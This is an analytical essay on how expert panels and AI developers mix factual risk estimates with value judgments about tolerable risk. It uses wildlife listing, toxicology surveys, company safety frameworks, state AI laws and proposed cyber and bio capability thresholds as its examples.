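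Even the shape of a formula can make one kind of mistake more common. Regan, Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Decision Rules for Categorizing Species’ Extinction Risk*, simulated listing decisions under three rules, using cut-offs from interviews with several biologists. The first rule counted only the chance of extinction within a fixed period. The second gave later extinctions exponentially less weight, and the third reduced the weight slowly at first and then quickly. All three were about equally good at classifying species correctly, but the first two made more overprotection errors, particularly when the data were uncertain, while the third made more balanced errors. A choice of formula that looks purely statistical can therefore affect how often a species gets protection it doesn't need.

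### What the public would accept

Officials might not mind biologists choosing the cut-off if most people would have chosen a similar one. Offer-Westort, Feltz and colleagues (2020), in *What is an endangered species?*, concluded that the public tolerates less risk than experts and policy makers do. Three quarters of the nearly 1,000 Americans they surveyed said a species deserved special protection if it had disappeared from more than 30% of its historic range. One of the researchers, in Michigan Tech's *What Is An Endangered Species?*, contrasts the public's view with the experts' cut-off of a 5% chance of extinction in 100 years. Before human activity increased the danger, a typical vertebrate species had about a 1% chance of dying out in 10,000 years, so the experts' cut-off is roughly 500 times the natural risk.

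The conclusion may well be right, but the two figures measure different things. A species could have lost 60% of its range long ago and still have a large, stable population that is very unlikely to die out this century. The respondents had also just read that most mammals have disappeared from half or more of their range, which may have affected their answers. The Humane Society of the United States and the Center for Biological Diversity helped fund the research, although the researchers say they didn't consult either group about the design or analysis. A fair comparison would give experts and the public the same information and ask them the same question.

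### Toxicologists and their employers

The bear experts were giving recommendations, so their answers were bound to include values. Surveys of toxicologists come closer to testing whether values affect factual judgments. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports a survey of 170 toxicologists in the United States. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues then repeated the survey in Canada, where 150 of 490 members of the national society replied, and in Britain, where 312 of 857 did. *Intuitive Toxicology II* gives the Canadian results and the American percentages, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) gives the British results.

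All three surveys asked whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that it will cause cancer in humans. They also asked, more generally, whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed.

| Country and claim | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
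| Canada, cancer | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Canada, general | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Britain, cancer | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Britain, general | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

In each country, industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. British industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests more than academics did, but less when a test had found cancer. Their agreement was 22 percentage points lower for the claim about cancer than for the general claim, while academics' agreement was slightly higher. Neil and colleagues report a similar pattern in the United States and call it an "affiliation bias".

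Toxicologists have good reasons to trust a positive result less. Of the British toxicologists, 85.5% thought that animal studies overestimate the danger to people because some cancers appear only at very high doses. That could explain why agreement fell, but not why it fell more in industry. Chance might explain part of the gap between industry and universities. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and the Canadian and British gaps could each be due to chance. But the American gap is much bigger, and all three are in the same direction.

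The toxicologists' general outlook had a weaker effect. Slovic and colleagues had toxicologists in Canada rate 38 hazards, from nuclear power to street drugs, and averaged each person's ratings. People with high averages also tended to see more danger in technical summaries of two unnamed chemicals. The correlations were between about 0.16 and 0.24, so outlook accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the technical judgments. In Britain the correlations were about 0.13 or 0.14, or roughly 2% of the variation. Four factors together, including being female and seeing nuclear power as very risky, accounted for 16% of the variation in one set of Canadian judgments. But the researchers chose those four from a long list because they fitted best, which tends to exaggerate the result.

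The toxicologists disagreed far more than these figures can explain. Only eight of the Canadians reached the same conclusions as an official US panel on all four animal experiments with one of the chemicals. So most of their disagreement must have come from something other than general outlook, such as how they read ambiguous data.

### Surveys of AI experts

Researchers have less evidence of this kind about AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more, assuming no new precautions. The study doesn't test whether the experts' values affected these estimates, but Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other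 experts. Each expert also rated only risks within their own field, where they may be especially concerned.

The researchers had to make value choices when they designed the severity scale. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. Treating the first two limits as equally bad implies a value of $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the $10 million in the earlier break-even example. At $10 million per death, a $100 billion loss would be as bad as 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across harms. But someone who reads only that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe can't tell whether the experts were imagining a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

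*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

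These differences are too large to be chance, but they concern worries, and nobody in this survey estimated a probability. The researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more worried about existential risk, yet they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the differences don't divide researchers simply into cautious and enthusiastic camps. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits. A panel organiser therefore can't safely infer an expert's risk tolerance from their risk estimate.

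### What a correlation cannot show

If experts who distrust AI companies give higher estimates of AI risk, their distrust may have raised the estimates, or they may have studied the risks first and come to distrust the companies as a result. The AGI figures are easy to explain in the second way, since a researcher who thinks AGI will never exist has no reason to worry about losing control of it and a good reason to complain about hype.

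People also choose their employers. A toxicologist who thinks most chemicals are harmless may be happier working for a chemical company, and the grizzly researchers note that people tend to join groups whose norms they already share. The groups also differed in other ways. In Britain, women made up 38.1% of academic toxicologists and 22.9% of those in industry, and women rated almost every hazard as riskier than men did. Industry toxicologists had more experience testing chemicals. Slovic and colleagues conclude that separating these causes would take further research.

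The distinction matters when choosing a panel. The organisers need better questions or a more varied panel if values are distorting the estimates. But if evidence has shaped the experts' values, excluding everyone with strong views about AI would remove some of the people who know most. A panel can run a small experiment to help tell these apart, though the easiest check requires only arithmetic.

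### Calculating the implied tolerance

The implied tolerance is the tolerance that can be calculated from a panel's threshold and its own risk estimates. A panel that requires safeguards from level 3 accepts the added risk from a level 2 model without them, but not the added risk from a level 3 model. In the two-expert example, the pooled estimates for those levels were 0.00316% and 0.0316% a year, so:

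0.00316% ≤ implied tolerance < 0.0316%

For an attack that kills 100,000 people, this means that the panel accepts at least three expected deaths a year but not 32. The company can then ask whether anyone meant to choose a figure in that range. It should also repeat the calculation for each expert:

| Estimates | Added risk at level 2 | Added risk at level 3 | Expert's private limit |
|---|---|---|---|
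| Expert A | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expert B | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Pooled | 0.00316% | 0.0316% | |

Each expert's private limit lies between that expert's own estimates for levels 2 and 3, as it should. But A's limit of 0.05% is outside the pooled range, so a company that used only the pooled figures would not learn that A accepts more risk than the panel appears to.

These ranges are wide because each level is ten times as dangerous as the one before. The panel can narrow them by considering an imaginary model between levels 2 and 3, with a pooled added risk of 0.01%. If the panel would require safeguards for that model, its tolerance is below 0.01%; otherwise it is at least 0.01%.

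Thompson and colleagues describe an attempt to work backwards from experts' verdicts. Eight scientists received identical forecasts of when each of 20 species might die out, and decided whether to list each one as endangered, threatened or neither. For 13 species, at least seven of the eight agreed on whether to protect it at all, but they often agreed much less on whether it was endangered. Because everyone had the same forecasts, these disagreements must have come mainly from different tolerances for risk or readings of the law.

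Thompson and colleagues then looked for cut-offs that roughly reproduced the scientists' verdicts. Probabilities from 2% to 8% and periods from 40 to 160 years all worked reasonably well. The strictest combination, 2% in 160 years, permits about a sixteenth of the yearly risk permitted by the loosest, 8% in 40 years. So even with 20 cases and eight experts, they got only a rough idea of how much risk the scientists would tolerate.

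A surprising implied tolerance can have explanations other than a hidden value judgment. The panel may have chosen level 3 because of cyberattacks, so the calculation for biological attacks reveals little. It may have distrusted its own estimates and left a margin for error, or found that nobody could yet test reliably for level 2. The panel should be able to say which explanation applies. The calculation also has to use the panel's own estimates, because other estimates would show only how much risk the threshold permits if they are right.

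### Comparing one hazard with another

People can usually say whether two dangers deserve the same treatment, even though few can say whether 0.01% a year is a reasonable tolerance. Suppose the panel also considers cyberattacks that kill 100,000 people. It estimates an added risk of 0.2% a year at level 3 and 2% at level 4, and requires safeguards only from level 4. The panel therefore accepts at least 0.2% a year for cyberattacks but less than 0.0316% for biological attacks. It is at least six times as tolerant of deaths from cyberattacks as of deaths from biological attacks, and should be asked to explain the difference.

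The US fisheries agency could have failed a test like this. DeMaster and colleagues noted that their definition of a threatened species was inconsistent with the ones the agency used for salmon and the Fish and Wildlife Service used. They also thought the lack of common guidelines had led to unfair decisions.

Different tolerances can be reasonable. Safeguards against cyberattacks might be far more disruptive than safeguards against biological attacks, because they could block the work of people who defend computer networks. People might also dread an epidemic more than a power cut that kills as many people. If the panel has already considered these reasons, it can write them down in a few sentences. If the two implied ranges overlap, the panel may have used the same tolerance for both, so it has no difference to explain.

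The unit of measurement can also create a false difference or hide a real one. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) gives the example of coal mines, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer per ton mined but slightly more dangerous per employee. An AI model with a billion users could look very safe in deaths per user and still cause more deaths than any other model. The panel should compare hazards in the same unit and check whether another sensible unit would reverse the result.

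### Changing the stakes

A factual estimate shouldn't depend on what somebody will do with it. To test whether the experts' estimates do, the organisers can randomly divide them into two groups and give both the same evidence and question, such as how many of 100 novices would complete a laboratory task with a model's help. They ask one group to imagine that the answer will determine whether a company may release the model, and the other to imagine that it will appear in a background report. If the first group gives much higher or lower estimates, the consequences have probably influenced them.

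Unlike the surveys, this test can show cause and effect, because people are randomly assigned to see one version or the other. Experts may still fail it. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading the same statistics, presented as either survival rates or death rates. The share who chose radiation was 44% with one wording and 18% with the other, and the effect was as strong for physicians as for everyone else. The participants were choosing treatments rather than estimating facts, but their choices show that the way figures are presented can influence even professionals who understand them.

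Most panels are too small for the test to detect anything but a large effect. Suppose the experts' estimates of a rare attack vary as widely as those of A and B suggest, with a standard deviation of 0.886 powers of ten. With ten experts in each group, chance alone would make the two geometric means differ by a factor of more than six about one time in twenty. With 100 in each group, that factor falls to about 1.8. Organisers could therefore run the test once on a large pool of experts and use the results to improve the questions for later panels.

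A difference may also have an innocent cause. An expert who hears that a release depends on the answer may conclude that the model is unusually capable. If the organisers change the stakes by describing a deadlier pathogen, the experts may reasonably think it is harder to grow. High stakes can also make people check their work more carefully, which is a sensible response to inductive risk. The experts' written reasons should help to show whether an estimate differs because an expert found more evidence, such as two further trials, or because they feared being wrong, which is not a good reason for a different estimate.

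### Comparing panels with different members

In 2016, the group guiding the recovery of Yellowstone's grizzlies consisted entirely of state and federal agency staff. Voting can turn a modest difference between individual experts into a very large one between panels. Suppose 20% of academics and 50% of agency staff would end protection, which is within the two-to-threefold difference in the survey. A randomly chosen panel of nine academics would have a majority for ending it about 2% of the time, compared with 50% of the time for a panel of nine agency staff.

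An organiser can check for unannounced value choices by giving the same evidence to two panels, for example one from AI companies and one from universities, and asking each for estimates and a recommended threshold. If the estimates are similar but the thresholds differ, the panels probably have different tolerances for risk. If the estimates differ too, the organiser should find the step in the risk model where they diverge and ask both panels for their evidence.

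Experts may give different estimates simply because they know different things. Company staff may have seen internal tests that academics haven't, and wildlife officials may know more about how states would manage bears after federal protection ended. Experts can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to their values, which may be why the virologists overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial.

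This test can also miss value choices that both panels share. At least one comparison group should therefore come from outside the field and see the experts' estimates before choosing a tolerance.

### Searching the report for unexplained words and numbers

The easiest test is to search a panel's report for words such as "significant", "substantial", "adequate", "conservative" and "acceptable", and to ask what number could replace each one and who would have to choose that number. If two people could accept all the evidence in the report and still choose different numbers, the word probably contains a value judgment.

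The word "pragmatic" in the AI Delphi study is a good example. The experts estimated each risk a second time, assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. The estimated chance of catastrophe remained above 10% for five risks. To make these estimates, each expert had to decide how much effort counted as pragmatic, which depends partly on how much they thought safety was worth. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget would bias the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. But someone who used these figures to judge whether precautions are worthwhile would be relying on 272 experts' unstated views of what cost is reasonable.

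The same report describes a 10% chance of catastrophe as "intolerable" under many risk governance systems. The experts estimated probabilities but didn't say which ones they would tolerate, so that judgment comes from Saeri and colleagues and the systems they cite. A reader who saw "intolerable" in a summary could easily attribute it to the panel.

Numbers, particularly round ones, can hide value judgments just as adjectives can. "A 5% chance within 100 years" looks far more precise than "in danger of extinction", but a reader still can't tell from it who chose 5% or why. To find out, a reader can trace the citations back until a source gives a reason. If the earliest source used the number only as an illustration, the panel has adopted a value judgment that perhaps nobody has defended.

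Many of the words a search finds will be harmless. "Significant" may be a statistical term, "acceptable" may be a quotation from a law, and a vague word in the summary may have an exact definition in an appendix. A search will also miss value judgments expressed in technical terms, such as the population level in the fisheries group's definition of an endangered species. To find those, a reader can ask the panel which assumptions, if changed, would move its threshold by a level, and then ask who chose each one and why.

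## How current AI thresholds and laws treat the two kinds of judgment

For any published AI threshold, an auditor can ask what has to be estimated, how much risk is tolerated, who chose that tolerance, and on what grounds. Companies and legislators usually name the harms they fear, and several now say how severe a harm must be to count, but they seldom state the highest probability of harm they would accept. Without that limit, a panel can estimate how likely a harm is but has nothing to compare the estimate with.

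### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July, recommends that any AI developer whose model crosses the threshold for known weapons make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. "Significantly" is as open to interpretation here as in the threshold itself.

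Anthropic also does not specify how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and addresses legal definitions in separate documents.

The policy is much clearer about who decides. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report, which covers the evidence about its models, the level of risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk, in that order. The company's own experts draft it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. On paper, this separates factual from value judgments fairly cleanly, although the same two people make the final decision on both. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term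 Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This rule is sensible because the choice of baseline can change the answer so much. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them, comment on the reasoning and the level of risk, but they don't choose how much risk is tolerable.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's April system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a safety report published with the model. Anthropic wrote there that its vaguely worded threshold for novel weapons, taken at face value, covered help that "many models already" provide. It considered this reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May. The threshold now concerns a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The new wording describes the danger better but may also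 permit more risk, and nobody outside the company can check whether it does because Anthropic hasn't stated how much risk it tolerates.

Anthropic's grounds for accepting risk have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy promised a pause if the company couldn't implement adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument combines a forecast about rivals with the question of what a company is responsible for, a value question that the choice of baseline also raises.

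Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A model whose estimated risk has not changed could therefore go from intolerable to tolerable because a rival caught up.

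### OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm

OpenAI defines severe harm more broadly for legal compliance than for its own purposes. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses.

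OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and it leaves a margin of safety. But its section on accepting risk doesn't give a probability, and without a definite limit, the margin has no definite size. OpenAI also records why it considers each model's risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning out of date. This is good practice because it gives later reviewers something to test.

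Under the company's framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The group's experts can therefore advise on the risk tolerance without having the final say, but everyone involved belongs to the company or its board.

OpenAI is more open about which error it prefers. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. In August it changed its safety practices partly because Astra might have reached the "Critical" level, and two weeks later it concluded that Astra had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that acts before it is sure accepts more false alarms to miss fewer dangers. But in the earlier example, two weeks of testing that found nothing still left a 1% chance that the model had the ability, and someone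 would have to decide whether that counts as ruled out.

Crossing the threshold did not stop the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. This is consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The most important value judgment was therefore whether the safeguards were sufficient, which an outsider cannot learn from the word "Critical".

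### Google DeepMind and three different baselines

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its risk assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", so it at least treats accepting a risk as a separate step. Of the three companies' thresholds, its are also the closest to risk thresholds. In the September 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the threshold doesn't quantify either the likelihood or the severity. In April 2026 the company added another kind of capability level for some types of risk.

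| Source | How severe | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Not "significantly more likely" |
| OpenAI, own framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently" minimized |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | "Severe scale" | "Additional expected harm" |

The companies are better at stating their baselines, but they have chosen different ones. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 5% of novices would succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 7% with those of 2023 and 12% with a new model. The new model raises the success rate by seven percentage points over the 2021 baseline but only five over the 2023 baseline,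 so it would cross a six-point threshold only if the company used the 2021 baseline.

A baseline set at a fixed year has a big advantage over one set by rivals' current products, because it can't rise through a series of small steps. But a company can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model crosses a threshold and then a moving one to decide whether to release it. Anthropic's policy allows this with the board's approval, so an auditor has to check the baseline at both stages.

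### The December 2025 scoring

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already used by any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

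Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They point out that an explicit figure would let others see if a company later relaxed its standards. Anthropic's revision in May, for example, is hard to judge without one.

The scores themselves involve value judgments, because someone had to choose the 65 criteria and their weights. The benchmark comes from earlier work by the same organisation, SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that they checked whether companies made commitments, not how good those commitments were. A company could therefore score well by stating a tolerance for risk that is far too high. The scoring also predates Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's legal framework, so the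 ranking may have changed, though Anthropic's newer policy still has no numerical tolerances.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Legislators in California and New York have set how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, so companies can't choose that level themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident.

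Elected legislators are the right people to choose figures like these, and their choices involve several value judgments. If reaching either limit is equally bad, each death or serious injury counts for $20 million, 200 times the value implied by the definition of catastrophe in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The single-incident rule excludes a model that helps criminals kill one person at a time, even if thousands die. The legal definition also covers far smaller disasters than the companies' biological thresholds, some of which are written with COVID-19 in mind. A company with excellent safeguards against a pandemic could therefore still have to consider a poisoning that kills 60 people.

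But the definition doesn't specify a probability, which is half of a risk threshold. The law covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", and an expert could reasonably apply those words to a yearly chance of 1% or of 0.001%. In practice, each developer either sets a probability in its own framework or leaves it out.

The penalties make it more attractive for developers to leave out a specific risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state could more easily enforce a promise to keep an added risk below 0.01% a year than a promise to keep it at an "acceptable level", which a company could hardly ever be shown to have broken. If legislators think estimates are still too poor for a legal limit, they could at least require each developer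 to state and explain its own risk tolerance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to this. Developers who sign it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria, but each developer sets its own criteria for accepting a risk. An official can therefore ask why a company considers a risk acceptable, which a Californian official can't easily do, but two companies can give different answers and both comply. OpenAI's legal framework has tiers of capability, a margin of safety and a written justification for each decision, but no number for acceptable risk. Its section on accepting risk doesn't make clear whether OpenAI would tolerate a 0.1% chance of 50 deaths.

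### An attempt at a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried in July to turn these different wordings into minimum thresholds that every company could share. For cyberattacks they start with a formula close to the one in Murray and colleagues' models:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They apply it to ten kinds of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, would add 20% more attempts if anyone could use it. The extra attempts would succeed 12% of the time and cost $10,000 each:

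80 million × 0.2 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion. These are all factual estimates, so an expert panel could replace every input without changing anyone's values. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. They started with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among the ten kinds. They left out any help that AI gives defenders. For attacks on large companies' networks, they assumed that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed, because the model completed 6 of 10 runs of a test attack. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives 8.4% instead, and they call this sevenfold gap an unsolved problem.

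Anterola and colleagues' choice of benchmark is harder to defend. They compare a yearly total of $67.9 billion, made up mostly of small crimes, with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, which is for a single incident. From this they calculate that safeguards would have to reduce criminals' effective access to 1.5% of what open public access would give them. With the high and low estimates of the cost of cybercrime, that target would range from about 0.7% to 7%.

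Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Their inputs can give a figure closer to the law's meaning, though. Only two of the ten kinds of attack have an average cost above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a strategic attack on a whole country, at $10 billion. The extra successes expected each year are:

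(60 × 0.02 × 0.002) + (12 × 0.02 × 0.001) = 0.00264

That is a chance of about 0.26% a year, or one in 380, which is probably too low. The model would lead to about one extra attack on a software supplier every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. If one in ten of those attacks cost more than $1 billion, the yearly chance of a catastrophe as the law defines it would be nearly 4%. This estimate depends mainly on how often an attack costs more than twice the average, which experts could study. It hardly depends on phishing, which accounts for the largest part of the $67.9 billion.

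A government may well want to limit ordinary fraud too. It would then need to decide how much yearly loss to tolerate, because the legislature's definition of a catastrophe doesn't set that amount.

### The first completed attack

Anterola and colleagues base their lowest cyber threshold on a simulated attack on a company's network rather than on these dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes all 32 steps of the attack. No model released before 2026 had done this. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues argue that the first completion marks a real change in what AI can do, and that a yes-or-no line is harder to dispute than a chosen success rate, such as 5%.

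The line has practical advantages. Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed it, and a company can't argue about what "significantly" means. It would also have treated the two models alike. OpenAI added safeguards for GPT-5.5 because of its cyber threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, the more successful model, and its July policy still has none.

But a line can be hard to dispute simply because people can't see what there is to dispute. The result depends on how many times the testers run the attack:

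| Model's true success rate | Chance of crossing the line in 10 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

A model has an even chance of crossing the threshold if its true success rate is about 7% with ten runs, or about 0.7% with 100. Choosing the number of runs is therefore much like choosing between those two rates, and whoever chooses it is deciding how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number in advance, which prevents cheating, but they don't say what it should be.

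They also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, in an attempt to keep a single lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the method they name, one success is always enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Anterola and colleagues also fix the computing budget, at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker who spends more might succeed at a task the model failed in testing. The testers therefore have to decide how rich an attacker to guard against, which is partly a factual judgment about what real criminals can afford and partly a value judgment about which of them the threshold should cover.

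On the same cost estimates, a publicly available model that never completes the test adds $49.9 billion a year in harm, because the estimates for fraud and simple malware don't depend on the test. A model that completes 2 of 10 runs adds $55.9 billion. A threshold between the two implies tolerating roughly $50 billion to $56 billion a year, about fifty times the $1 billion yardstick. The true figure for a weaker model is probably lower, since it would help fraudsters less, and Anterola and colleagues say the threshold would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. But a panel that believed these estimates and meant to tolerate $1 billion would have to set a much lower threshold.

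A yes-or-no line is a reasonable trigger for closer attention, and a company could adopt one now. But treating the first time a model completes the task as the point at which the risk becomes too great conceals a value choice, because when an ability first appeared can't establish how much risk is too much. A panel that wants to use the line should publish the number of runs, the budget and the largest success rate that the test could easily miss, and ask whoever is responsible for the risk tolerance to approve them.

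### Thresholds for biology and AI research

Anterola and colleagues decline to set a biological threshold because they couldn't find a test that is hard enough for current models, is accepted across companies, and covers the whole route from an idea to an attack. They conclude that expert elicitation would have to supply most of the numbers, since there have been so few real attacks to learn from. They do sketch a possible threshold. It would apply if a model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, for example two, in the most pessimistic tenth of simulated results, and if it helped at the stages that currently stop attackers.

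Both the factor of two and the pessimistic tenth are value choices. A ratio is also a poor substitute for a tolerance, which has to limit an absolute amount of risk. A cut-off at two can also look more exact than the evidence allows. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores on a written protocol by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's signal of two. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so chance could easily have put either model above two.

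For AI systems that speed up AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their tolerance on the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's involves progress at twice the normal rate, and OpenAI's involves five times the normal rate for "several months". A year at double speed produces 12 months of extra progress, as do three months at five times the normal speed (15 months of progress in three). Anterola and colleagues therefore regard the two as equivalent in extra progress, and choose the five-times version because it is less demanding and every company should be able to accept it.

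This is a sensible way to get agreement on a minimum, but it also means choosing the most permissive tolerance available. The two versions are equivalent only if it doesn't matter how suddenly the progress arrives, and it would matter a great deal to a government that needs a year to prepare for new dangers. The choice affected the result for Mythos Preview, which arrived after progress at about 2.7 times the earlier trend. That is above two but well below five, although Anthropic also requires signs that automation caused the speed-up.

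Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. In a November securities filing, it said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. By counting expectations, Anthropic accepted a greater risk of a false alarm to get an earlier warning. A company that counted only observed progress could have reported, from the same evidence, that it had not met the threshold.

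### Proposals from autumn 2026

Two American proposals from this autumn would give the government a larger role. Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, federal agencies and national laboratories would set both the hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards for each level. The laboratories are well placed to estimate what a model at each level could do, because they have scientists who understand weapons and they don't profit from releasing a model. But choosing the safeguards also requires a value judgment about how much risk should remain and how much useful work the safeguards may block. If the same scientists settle both questions, the laboratories will be mixing factual and value judgments, as the companies do now. Congress or an agency could avoid this by first publishing a risk tolerance and then asking the laboratories which safeguards would meet it.

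Anthropic's draft bill would leave much more to the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the evidence was inconclusive, the release would go ahead. Anthropic's own policy instead recommends requiring the developer to make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

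Neither arrangement is neutral between the two errors. Suppose a court required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not. By the error-cost formula, a 50% limit makes sense only if missing a catastrophe is no worse than blocking a safe model. Someone who thought it 99 times worse would want to act above 1%. There is good reason to make the government prove its case, since officials could otherwise block a model for political reasons or to help a competitor. But solid evidence for whatever probability the government claims would meet that concern, even if the probability is low. A court could demand convincing proof that a model adds more than 0.02% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, if Congress had first written the 0.02% into the law.
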